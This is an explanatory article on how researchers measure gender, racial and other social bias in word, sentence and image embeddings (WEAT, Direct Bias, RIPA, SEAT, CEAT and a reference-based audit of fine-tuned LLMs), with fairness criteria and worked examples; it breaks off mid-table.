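# Measuring bias in learned representations, and what counts as unfair

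## What is a learned representation, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A learned representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a trained machine-learning model assigns to an item such as a word, a document, an image or a person's record. Similar items receive similar lists, so a program can estimate how alike two items are by comparing their numbers. Search engines, recommendation systems and tools that match CVs to job adverts rely on this. The models learn from text and images that people made, so they pick up people's associations with gender, race, age and religion along with ordinary meanings. Researchers have measured these associations in earnest since about 2016, but they still disagree about how far to trust the measurements and what would make an association unfair.

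### From neighbouring words to numbers

The method relies on linguists' observation in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. A computer can make the same guess by counting which words appear near each other.

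A word can be represented by counting how often every other word appears within a few words of it in a large body of text. These counts form the word's vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from Wikipedia. Using only the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", the vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The last two resemble each other, although the numbers for "information" are about twice as large.

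Cosine similarity puts a figure on the resemblance. Picture each vector as an arrow from a common starting point; the measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is .996 for "digital" and "information" and .018 for "cherry" and "information". Common words have large counts with almost everything, so without the division they would look similar to almost every word.

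Raw counts make clumsy vectors, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary and zeros in most places. Since the early 2010s researchers have preferred short vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, that a program learns by prediction. The best-known method is skip-gram, part of a software package named word2vec, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, refined at Google. It works like this:

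1. Every word starts with random numbers. (Strictly it has two vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as a neighbour.)
2. The program moves through the text. On reaching "tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes "apricot" and a real neighbour, "jam", and draws between two and twenty other words at random, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix".
3. It estimates the probability that a word c is a real neighbour of w as 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w)), where c·w is the sum of products from the top of the cosine formula. The better the two vectors line up, the higher the probability.
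4. It then shifts the numbers slightly, so that "apricot" and "jam" line up better and "apricot" and "Tolstoy" worse.

Mikolov and colleagues used this method on a billion words of news, with a vocabulary of 692,000. Nobody supplies definitions, and no single number in a finished vector has a clear interpretation, but the geometry is still orderly. For example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris".

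Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear next to each other. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish first-order association, between words that appear together ("wrote" and "book"), from second-order association, between words that appear near similar words ("wrote" and "said"). Learned vectors draw heavily on second-order association, so counting phrases and comparing vectors can give opposite results, which matters for the nurse example below.

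### Sentences, pictures and what people do with them

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer accessory. Later models, starting with the BERT family, compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the sentence around it. These vectors can then be combined into one for a whole text. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current Google model does this. The model splits the input into small units (tokens), computes a vector for each token that takes all the others into account, averages these vectors, and converts the average into a final list of 3,072 numbers. Training uses matching pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjusts the model so that cosine similarity is high for matching pairs and low for mismatched ones.

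A picture and its caption can also form a matching pair. That is how text, images, audio and video come to share a single space, both in this model and in smaller open ones such as *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A program can then classify pictures without any training on the categories. In *Clipstral* (2026), another model of this type, the program compares a picture's vector with the vectors for the category names and takes the best match.

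Search works in much the same way, with the query's vector in place of the picture's. So does much recruitment software. Yadav (2026) explains in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* that the software places a CV and a job advert in the same space and uses their similarity to rank candidates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) treats this combination of embedding and cosine similarity as the core of modern matching systems. Engineers can also build a classifier on top of the vectors. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *FairLangProc*, where a second, smaller component called the "head" learns from labelled examples to turn a vector into a decision.

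In all these cases, the person's outcome depends on the vector that represents them. Yadav therefore concludes that any demographic associations a model has learned are an input to every ranking that follows. How much they affect the final ranking is a separate, empirical question.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call an embedding biased do not all mean the same thing. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir cite a 2020 survey which found that machine-learning researchers use the word in many ways, often without discussing what it means. They start from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". This definition is useful mainly because it leads us to ask which norm is meant, a question with at least three common answers.

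In statistics, the norm is accuracy, so bias can be defined only where there is a true value. An estimate is biased if its expected value, roughly its average over many repetitions, differs from the true value. Bathroom scales that read two kilos heavy are biased in this sense.

Much of the work on embeddings uses "bias" for an association between a group and an attribute, meaning that the vectors for that group lie closer to the attribute than the vectors for another group do. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, adapt Kelly's later remarks on symmetry to define bias as the violation of a symmetry that the context makes relevant, and they stress that many such violations are harmless. For example, an embedding may associate both "prostate" and "doctor" more strongly with "male" than with "female". They see no reason to act on the first association but call the second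 unacceptable. The two associations are geometrically alike, so geometry alone can't explain why only one is unacceptable.

In everyday speech, and in most discussion of racial or gender bias, bias is a departure from fairness in which someone is treated worse than they were due. To establish bias in this sense, one has to identify the treatment and the person who received it, and explain what that person was owed.

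The case of "nurse" shows how much these meanings differ. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news articles. The vector for "nurse" lies nearer to "she" than to "he". They note that being close to "woman" would mean little by itself, since nurses are human and "nurse" is fairly close to "man" too. They take the difference between the two distances to suggest bias. They also set aside words such as "brother" and "businesswoman", which have a gender by definition, whereas "nurse" does not. The association between "nurse" and "she" is therefore bias in the second sense.

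Whether the vector is inaccurate depends on what it is supposed to estimate, which the training procedure doesn't settle. If the target is how often words occur together, the vector's lean toward women is in the wrong direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention gender only when it is unexpected. A plain count of such phrases would make "nurse" a more masculine word than "quarterback". If the target is the workforce in a country where nine nurses in ten are women, the direction is right, but it is hard to tell whether the vector leans too far because no agreed rule converts a cosine into a percentage. If the target is the dictionary definition of a nurse, which doesn't mention gender, any lean is a mistake.

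The association also doesn't show that anyone has been treated unfairly. A historian might use the embedding to study how newspapers wrote about nursing, and removing the association would remove what the historian wants to study. A hospital might use the same embedding to rank applicants by the similarity of their CVs to the word "nurse". If two CVs differ only in their pronouns, the man may rank lower for a reason unrelated to his ability to nurse, which is unfair to him. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a similar hypothetical about web search, in which two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. An embedding that places computing terms closer to male names ranks John's page above Mary's. In both the hospital and search examples, the unfairness comes from how the embedding is used. A hospital can also unfairly turn men away even if its embedding places "nurse" exactly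 halfway between "he" and "she".

The association may still be relevant to fairness. It may be good evidence of later harm, and some philosophers hold that even an accurate association can wrong people, but each of these claims needs its own argument.

### Measuring the vectors and measuring the outcomes

One of the two ways to measure bias is with an embedding measure, also called an intrinsic measure, which uses only the vectors. The crudest version for a single word would be cos(nurse, she) − cos(nurse, he). The most widely used embedding measure, the 2017 Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), makes a similar comparison using lists of words. Yadav instead uses real biographies labelled by profession and gender, and computes the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession. A high average counts as low bias because it means the model represents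 men and women in the same job similarly.

An application measure, also known as an extrinsic measure, compares what a finished system does for different groups. For a hiring system, it might compare the shares of female and male applicants who made the shortlist, or how often the system rejected women and men who would have done the job well. Some measures fit neither description neatly. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues list a family that compares the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences, such as "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer", and another that examines text the model has written.

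Embedding measures are easy to run, and developers can use them before anyone has decided what the vectors are for. An application measure requires an application, and its result holds for that application with its particular data and users, but it captures something much closer to what people complain about. If embedding scores reliably predicted application scores, developers could use the easier measure and still learn about the problems people complain about, so researchers have since done many studies to test whether they do.

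### Comparing what happens to groups

Most application measures start from a count of right and wrong decisions. In a hypothetical example, a screening tool considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the employer later learns who was suitable.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, shortlisted (true positive) | 40 | 16 |
| Suitable, rejected (false negative) | 10 | 4 |
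| Unsuitable, shortlisted (false positive) | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (true negative) | 40 | 64 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the tool is meant to predict. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

Statistical parity requires that groups receive the positive decision at equal rates. The tool shortlists 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so it fails this criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the criterion resembles disparate impact in American law.

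Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool shortlists, which is 10 of 50 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects, which is 10 of 50 in group A and 4 of 20 in group B. All four rates are 20%, so the tool satisfies equalized odds.

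Calibration within groups applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. It requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. For example, in each group, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should be suitable. The table has no scores, but it shows a related imbalance in that 80% of the shortlisted applicants from group A are suitable, compared with 50% of those from group B.

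A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another with real numbers as well as invented ones, and researchers have studied the conflict between the criteria in its own right. A more basic problem is that equalized odds and calibration both rely on a record of who was really suitable. In practice, that record may consist of ratings by biased managers, so the base rates calculated from it can be wrong too.

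The criteria also differ in how well they fit the two kinds of harm that researchers usually distinguish. An allocative harm is the loss of a good or an opportunity, such as a job or a loan. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes a well-known example, a recruitment model that Amazon has since abandoned. Amazon had trained it on past hiring data dominated by men, and it marked down CVs that contained terms associated with women. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, even if nobody loses an opportunity as a result. Rudolph and colleagues quote an early language model, GPT-2, which continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute".

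One embedding can contribute to both. The vector for "nurse" might keep a man from getting an interview if a hospital uses the embedding to rank CVs, and it might fill a page of image results with women if a search engine uses it. The interview is a decision about a person, and the criteria above apply directly to such decisions. To judge the page of pictures, someone first has to decide what a fair page would contain, such as equal numbers of men and women or the proportions found among working nurses.

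## How do association tests measure bias in an embedding?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) copies the design of a psychology experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, people use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the flowers and insects swap keys. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) explains that someone who associates flowers with pleasantness takes less time to pair the two than to pair insects with pleasantness. The gap in reaction time measures the association. The test is appealing partly because it can detect associations that people would not report and may not know they have.

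Because vectors have no reaction times, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used cosine similarity instead in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, so that two vectors close together count as the equivalent of a quick response. *Science* published the paper in 2017, and most later embedding measures either extend its test or try to improve on it.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

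WEAT needs four lists of words. Two hold target words, for example mathematics (X: "algebra", "geometry") and the arts (Y: "poetry", "dance"). The other two hold attribute words, for example male terms (A: "man", "he") and female terms (B: "woman", "she"). Social groups can be the targets or the attributes. In the tests of racial bias, first names are the targets, and pleasant and unpleasant words are the attributes.

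The calculation starts with an association score for each target word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score for "algebra" means that it lies closer, on average, to the male terms than to the female ones. The test statistic then compares the two target lists, which must be equally long:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

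This number grows with the length of the lists, so Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size, which divides the gap between the two lists by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The effect size, d, runs from −2 to 2. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, give the usual reading, borrowed from psychology, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Zero means that the two target lists lean toward A to the same degree on average, though both could still lean. For example, d would be zero if mathematics and the arts were equally close to the male terms and equally far from the female ones.

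The last step is a permutation test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the result. If the division into mathematics and arts made no difference, then dealing the same words into two lists at random would often give a statistic just as large. The p-value is the share of all equal splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) of the target words whose statistic exceeds the observed one:

p = share of splits with S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

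### A worked example

Suppose that "algebra" scores 0.3, "geometry" 0.1, "poetry" −0.1 and "dance" −0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The mathematics words average 0.2 and the arts words −0.2, a gap of 0.4. The four scores average zero, so their standard deviation is the square root of (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 4, or about 0.224. The effect size is 0.4 / 0.224 ≈ 1.79, close to the maximum. (Software that divides by three instead of four in the standard deviation gives 1.55.)

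Dividing all four scores by ten gives 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. The gap shrinks to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.0224, so the effect size is still 1.79. Yet "algebra" is now closer to the male terms by only 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. A large effect size means that the gap between the two lists is large relative to the spread of the words' scores, so even tiny differences can produce one.

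For the permutation test, there are six ways to choose two of the four words for the mathematics side:

| Words placed in X | Words placed in Y | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| algebra, geometry (the real split) | poetry, dance | 0.8 |
| algebra, poetry | geometry, dance | 0.4 |
| algebra, dance | geometry, poetry | 0 |
| geometry, poetry | algebra, dance | 0 |
| geometry, dance | algebra, poetry | −0.4 |
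| poetry, dance | algebra, geometry | −0.8 |

No split beats the real one, so the formula gives p = 0. This overstates the evidence because the formula doesn't count the real split, which is one of the six. Counting it gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17, which is too high to count as evidence by the usual standards. With four words, that is the lowest p-value the test can give. Dividing the scores by ten doesn't change the p-value either, because all six statistics shrink by the same factor.

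Longer lists solve the problem of having too few splits. The words in two lists of eight can be split equally in 12,870 ways, and those in two lists of 25 in about 126 trillion, so programs usually test a sample of the splits instead of every one. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) describes a shortcut that draws at most 100,000 splits, fits a normal curve to their statistics and reads the p-value off the curve.

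### What Caliskan and colleagues found

The 2017 paper applied WEAT to vectors from GloVe, a method broadly similar to word2vec, in which the similarity of two words reflects how likely they are to appear close together. GloVe's developers had already trained the vectors on 840 billion words of web text. Caliskan and colleagues chose these ready-made vectors partly to limit their own freedom to pick a convenient embedding, and partly because such a large corpus provides vectors even for fairly uncommon names.

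They ran ten tests, each modelled on an earlier finding about people. Two concern preferences that hardly anyone would object to, for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons. Three compare European-American with African-American first names, three concern gender, one compares young people's names with old people's, and one asks whether mental illness is closer than physical illness to words for "temporary". For three of the gender tests, the effect sizes compare with those from the IAT as follows:

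| Association | People (IAT) | GloVe vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

All three tests used lists of eight words. The p-values for the vectors were below 0.001 for career and family, and about 0.01 for the other two. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) reran several of the tests on the same GloVe vectors and obtained effect sizes of 1.50 for flowers, insects and pleasantness, and 1.41 for European-American names, African-American names and pleasantness. So by this measure, the racial association is about as strong as the association of flowers with pleasant things.

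The table shows that the associations run in the same direction in people and in the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues found the same directions when they repeated every test on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, where all the effects were again large and statistically significant. But the first row doesn't show that the vectors are more than twice as sexist as people. The effect size in an IAT reflects how much the human subjects vary, whereas the "subjects" in WEAT are words, and they warn that neither the effect sizes nor the p-values have the same interpretation in the two tests.

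The same paper introduced a companion, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which checks vectors against statistics about the world. It gives each word its own normalized score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together)

For 50 occupations, the score for closeness to female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation in 2015 American labour statistics. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the score correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census. Caliskan and colleagues remark that some associations are therefore accurate. The occupations result needs some care because the test handles only single words, so they had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and drop occupations that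 could not be shortened. A high correlation also shows only that the vectors rank occupations in roughly the right order, not whether the gap between "nurse" and "plumber" is as wide as it should be.

### The gender direction and Direct Bias

WEAT always has to compare two lists of target words. A developer who wants to know how gendered occupations are overall in an embedding has no obvious second list to compare them with. Bolukbasi and colleagues, working at the same time as Caliskan's group, built a measure that needs only one target list.

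Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a direction in the embedding that represents gender. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a vector that points from one word to the other. Subtracting "man" from "woman" should in principle give the same vector, but it doesn't, partly because words have other uses. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb used of regulations. The researchers therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that captures more of their variation than any other. It explained most of the variation, far more than the top direction does for ten random vectors, and they called it the gender direction, g.

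To check that word pairs such as she–he capture what people mean by gender, American crowdworkers were asked for words that are gendered by definition ("waitress") or by stereotype ("sewing"). Each word was then classified by which half of a pair it lay closer to. Classification with she–he was correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. Mary–John was less accurate on the definitional words, at 75%.

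Direct Bias averages how far a list N of words that ought to be neutral lines up with g:

DirectBias_c = (1 / |N|) × sum over w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

The vertical bars around the cosine remove its sign, so a word that leans male can't cancel one that leans female. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. A word counts in proportion to its lean when c = 1, while any lean counts as 1 when c = 0. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0 for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. Direct Bias is zero only if every word in N is at right angles to the gender direction, a more demanding condition than WEAT requires for a zero.

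For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, Direct Bias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi et al. take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a randomly chosen direction in 300 dimensions would have an average overlap of about 0.05 with the gender direction g, so the figure is less striking than they suggest. The individual words are better evidence. The occupations furthest toward "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest toward "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. Across occupations, a word's position between "she" and "he" had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped it was.

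Gender can also shape the similarity of two words that are both supposed to be neutral. In the same embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias and estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender. They remove from both vectors the part that lies along g, stretch what remains back to length 1, and compute the similarity again:

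β(w, v) = (w·v − w′·v′) / (w·v)

Here w′ and v′ are the adjusted vectors. For "softball" and "receptionist", β is 67%, so removing the gender component removes about two thirds of their similarity. For "softball" and "pitcher", β is −1%, so their similarity barely changes, which is the desired result because pitchers play softball.

### Three more ways to score a vector

Other researchers have replaced the cosine, the pair of attribute lists, or both. *WEFE*, a framework by Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez for comparing such measures, describes two of these alternatives.

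Relative Norm Distance (RND), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2018, works with straight-line distances. It averages the vectors for each group into a single point and measures how far each neutral word is from the two points:

RND = sum over n in N of ( |x̄ − n| − |ȳ − n| )

Here x̄ is the average vector for one group, say men, and ȳ the average for the other, say women. A positive total means that the neutral words lie closer to women on average. Opposite stereotypes can cancel in RND, unlike in Direct Bias, so a total of zero can mean either that every word is equally far from both groups or that, for example, "carpenter" is 0.2 closer to men and "nurse" is 0.2 closer to women. Garg and colleagues designed RND to follow changes over time, using embeddings trained on texts from different periods, and found that certain adjectives and occupations had moved closer to particular groups.

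Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), from Sweeney and Najafian in 2019, brings in a classifier. Caliskan and colleagues had already described a hypothetical program that rates film reviews by how close their words lie to positive and negative ones. Since European-American names lie closer to pleasant words, such a program would rate a review more highly if the actors had those names. RNSB tests a program of this general kind directly:

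1. Take a dictionary of positive and negative words and train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell them apart from their vectors.
2. Apply the classifier to words for groups, such as "American", "Mexican" and "Canadian", and record the probability it assigns to each word being negative.
3. Divide each probability by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the results P(w).
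4. Measure how far P is from an even distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

For n group words, this gives

RNSB = sum over w of P(w) × log( n × P(w) )

If the classifier gives three nationalities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and RNSB is about 0.059 with natural logarithms. The lowest possible score is zero, which occurs when all the groups have the same probability of being classified as negative. That is true whether the shared probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so RNSB detects unequal treatment of the groups but not equal hostility toward all of them. Its practical advantage over WEAT is that it handles any number of groups at once.

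The relational inner product association (RIPA) stays closer to Bolukbasi's geometry. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, start from the same kind of direction, the first principal component b of a set of difference vectors, scaled to length 1. A word's score is its inner product with b, the sum of products on the top line of the cosine formula:

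RIPA(w) = w·b

RIPA doesn't divide by the length of w, because the length can carry information about the word. The score can therefore lie anywhere between −|w| and |w|. Its sign shows which word in the pair w is more associated with.

RIPA's main attraction is that its zero has a meaning in terms of the original text. When one pair (x, y) defines the direction and the vectors reproduce the training statistics perfectly, Ethayarajh and colleagues show that for skip-gram vectors

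RIPA(w) = k × log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) )

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and k depends on the pair and the model. A score of zero then means that w is exactly as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". Real vectors reproduce the statistics only approximately, so the difference between the score the text predicts and the score the vector has is an estimate of what training added.

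Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender association predicted from the text with the one measured in skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, using negative numbers for an association with women. For "nurse", the predicted association is −0.190 and the measured one is −1.047. For "king", they are 0.058 and 0.200. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while for 200 neutral words it changed little, from 0.125 to 0.119. The researchers attribute the increase to second-order association, which can bring the vector for "nurse" closer to "woman" even if the two words seldom appear together. The predicted figures depend on two constants that they had to estimate, so the exact amount of amplification is less certain than the contrast between stereotyped and neutral words.

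RIPA has no significance test, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it shouldn't have one. Whether an association could be due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, which the finished vectors don't record.

### Sentences and words in context

All these measures require a single vector for each word. In a model such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in, so anyone running WEAT on the model has to choose the sentence first.

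The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts each word into "semantically bleached" sentences, which add as little meaning as possible. For example, "Katie" becomes "This is Katie" and "love" becomes "There is love". The model turns each sentence into a vector, and the WEAT formulas then apply unchanged. If a model produces one vector per token, researchers must also choose how to get a single vector for the sentence. May and colleagues averaged the token vectors for some models, used the last token's vector for others, and for BERT used the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence. The software package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues leaves this choice to the user.

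May and colleagues tested seven models. Their effect sizes for single words and for bleached sentences include these:

| Test | Input | GloVe (averaged) | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | word | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | sentence | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European-/African-American names, pleasantness | word | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
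| | sentence | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career and family | word | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | sentence | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The three models on the right, all from 2018, look far less biased than GloVe. May and colleagues caution against that conclusion because SEAT can detect bias but can't show that there is none. The flowers test supports their caution. BERT's word-level score of 0.22 was not statistically significant, yet it is hard to believe that BERT had learned nothing about whether people find flowers or insects more pleasant.

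Whole sentences also made it possible to test stereotypes that are hard to express in single words. To test the stereotype of the angry black woman, May and colleagues compared black and white women's names with adjectives such as "loud" and their opposites. The stereotype appeared clearly in GloVe and two sentence encoders trained before BERT. They also tested a double bind documented by psychologists, in which people see a woman who clearly succeeds in a male-dominated job as unlikeable, and one whose success is unclear as incompetent. This test needs sentences that describe the woman's job and performance, such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills". After correcting for the number of tests they ran, May and colleagues found no significant association in these sentences. Significant associations between women and incompetence remained only in the bleached versions, which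 don't mention a job.

Bleached template sentences are unusual contexts for a word. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced them with sentences from real text in their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes the procedure, in which each word has a pool of 10,000 random sentences from Reddit comments. The program picks one sentence for each word, computes a WEAT effect size from the resulting vectors, and repeats this many times with new picks. This produces a distribution of effect sizes, because the same words may show a strong association in some contexts and a weak or opposite one in others.

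CEAT summarizes the distribution with a random-effects model, a technique that medical researchers use to pool trials whose true effects may differ. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

CES = (sum of vᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of vᵢ), with vᵢ = 1 / (variance within sample i + variance between samples)

Suppose one draw gives an effect size of 0.9 with a variance of 0.1, another gives 0.1 with a variance of 0.3, and the variance between samples is 0.1. The weights are 1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the more precise draw counts for more, and the combined effect size is (4.5 + 0.25) / 7.5, or about 0.63. A combined score of zero means that the associations balance out over the sampled contexts. This can happen even when a model has strong associations in both directions, so the spread is as important as the average.

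The corpus also matters, because Reddit comments are only one of many kinds of context. CEAT is still in use, and *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) applies it to teaching material written by AI.

### Pictures

The WEAT formulas also work on vectors that don't come from words. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied them to models that had learned from unlabelled web images. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) replaces the word lists with sets of pictures. To test the flower and insect association, it compares the model's vectors for pictures of flowers, pictures of insects, and pictures that stand for "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The effect size and permutation test are the same as in WEAT.

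The collection contains 15 tests and about 200 images. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the images came from earlier IATs, the CIFAR-100 image dataset and Google Image Search. Steed and Caliskan reproduced eight biases that psychologists had documented in people, including associations involving flowers and insects, race, and gender. They were also the first to measure associations with weight and disability in models of this kind.

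Unlike the word "woman", a photograph of a woman also includes a background, clothing and lighting, any of which can affect the vector. The user also has to choose which layer of the model to take the vector from. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the right layer depends on the model and how its developers trained it. Ono and colleagues list further versions of the test for speech models and for systems that generate video.

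### Measuring change against a reference model

Developers usually take an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may want to know whether this has made the model more biased. They can compare SEAT scores from before and after fine-tuning, but a change in the score may have nothing to do with the groups, because fine-tuning can reshape the whole space of vectors.

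Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, get around this by describing each sentence through its similarities to a fixed set of other sentences. The method compares an audited model with a reference, usually the model before fine-tuning:

1. Both models process the same sentences: neutral ones about a social group, positive ones such as "This person is trustworthy", negative ones such as "This person is unreliable", and 1,000 neutral "anchor" sentences. For each sentence, the program averages the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token, at the final layer.
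2. The program replaces each sentence's vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the 1,000 anchors. The 37th number now means "similarity to anchor 37" in both models, even if their original spaces differ.
3. Within each model, it computes B, the average distance from the group's sentences to the negative sentences minus their average distance to the positive ones. A higher B means a more positive association.
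4. It subtracts one result from the other:

ΔB = B(audited model) − B(reference model)

A negative ΔB means the group has moved toward the negative sentences, which Jeliński and colleagues read as an increase in bias. Zero means no net movement, so if the reference model was already prejudiced, an equally prejudiced audited model will score zero.

To test whether ΔB tracks what models write, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, three families of open models, on harmful and harmless data. They then blended the harmful and harmless versions in different proportions to produce a series of models from safe to harmful. They scored the models' output on three benchmarks, which measured harmful responses, agreement with stereotypes, and toxic text. In 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and fine-tuning method, ΔB fell significantly as the benchmark's bias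 score rose. The strongest correlation was −0.84, for Llama on the stereotype benchmark. The weakest was −0.04, for Gemma on harmful responses, with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added parameters. The significance tests treat different groups within one model as independent, which they are not. When the researchers allowed for that, 14 of the 18 correlations remained clearly negative.

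Blended models are somewhat artificial, so the researchers also trained 21 Llama models separately on mixtures with different shares of harmful data. The correlation was −0.87 on the stereotype benchmark but only −0.38 on toxic text. On the task of picking out Llama models whose harmful responses had increased, SEAT scored 0.78 and the new method 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both parts of the new distance measure seem to matter, since using the anchors with ordinary cosine similarity, or straight-line distance without the anchors, lowered the score to just under 0.8.

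An audit takes about three minutes per model, compared with nine minutes to two and a half hours for the benchmarks, but it requires access to the hidden states of both models. Although the program computes a separate ΔB for each group, Jeliński and colleagues found that it detects a rise in bias for the model as a whole but doesn't reliably identify which groups are affected. They tested it on models of four to eight billion parameters that they had deliberately biased with harmful training data. It is not yet known whether ΔB would detect the smaller, accidental shifts that ordinary fine-tuning might cause.

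## How far can an association score be trusted?

The result of an association test can depend heavily on which words are chosen for its lists. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this by picking attribute words that produced the WEAT result they wanted. In the same embedding, "door" scored as more masculine than "curtain" with one pair of attribute words and more feminine with another.

### Choosing the words

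They tested three pairs of target words, each with three pairs of attribute words:

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Verdict |
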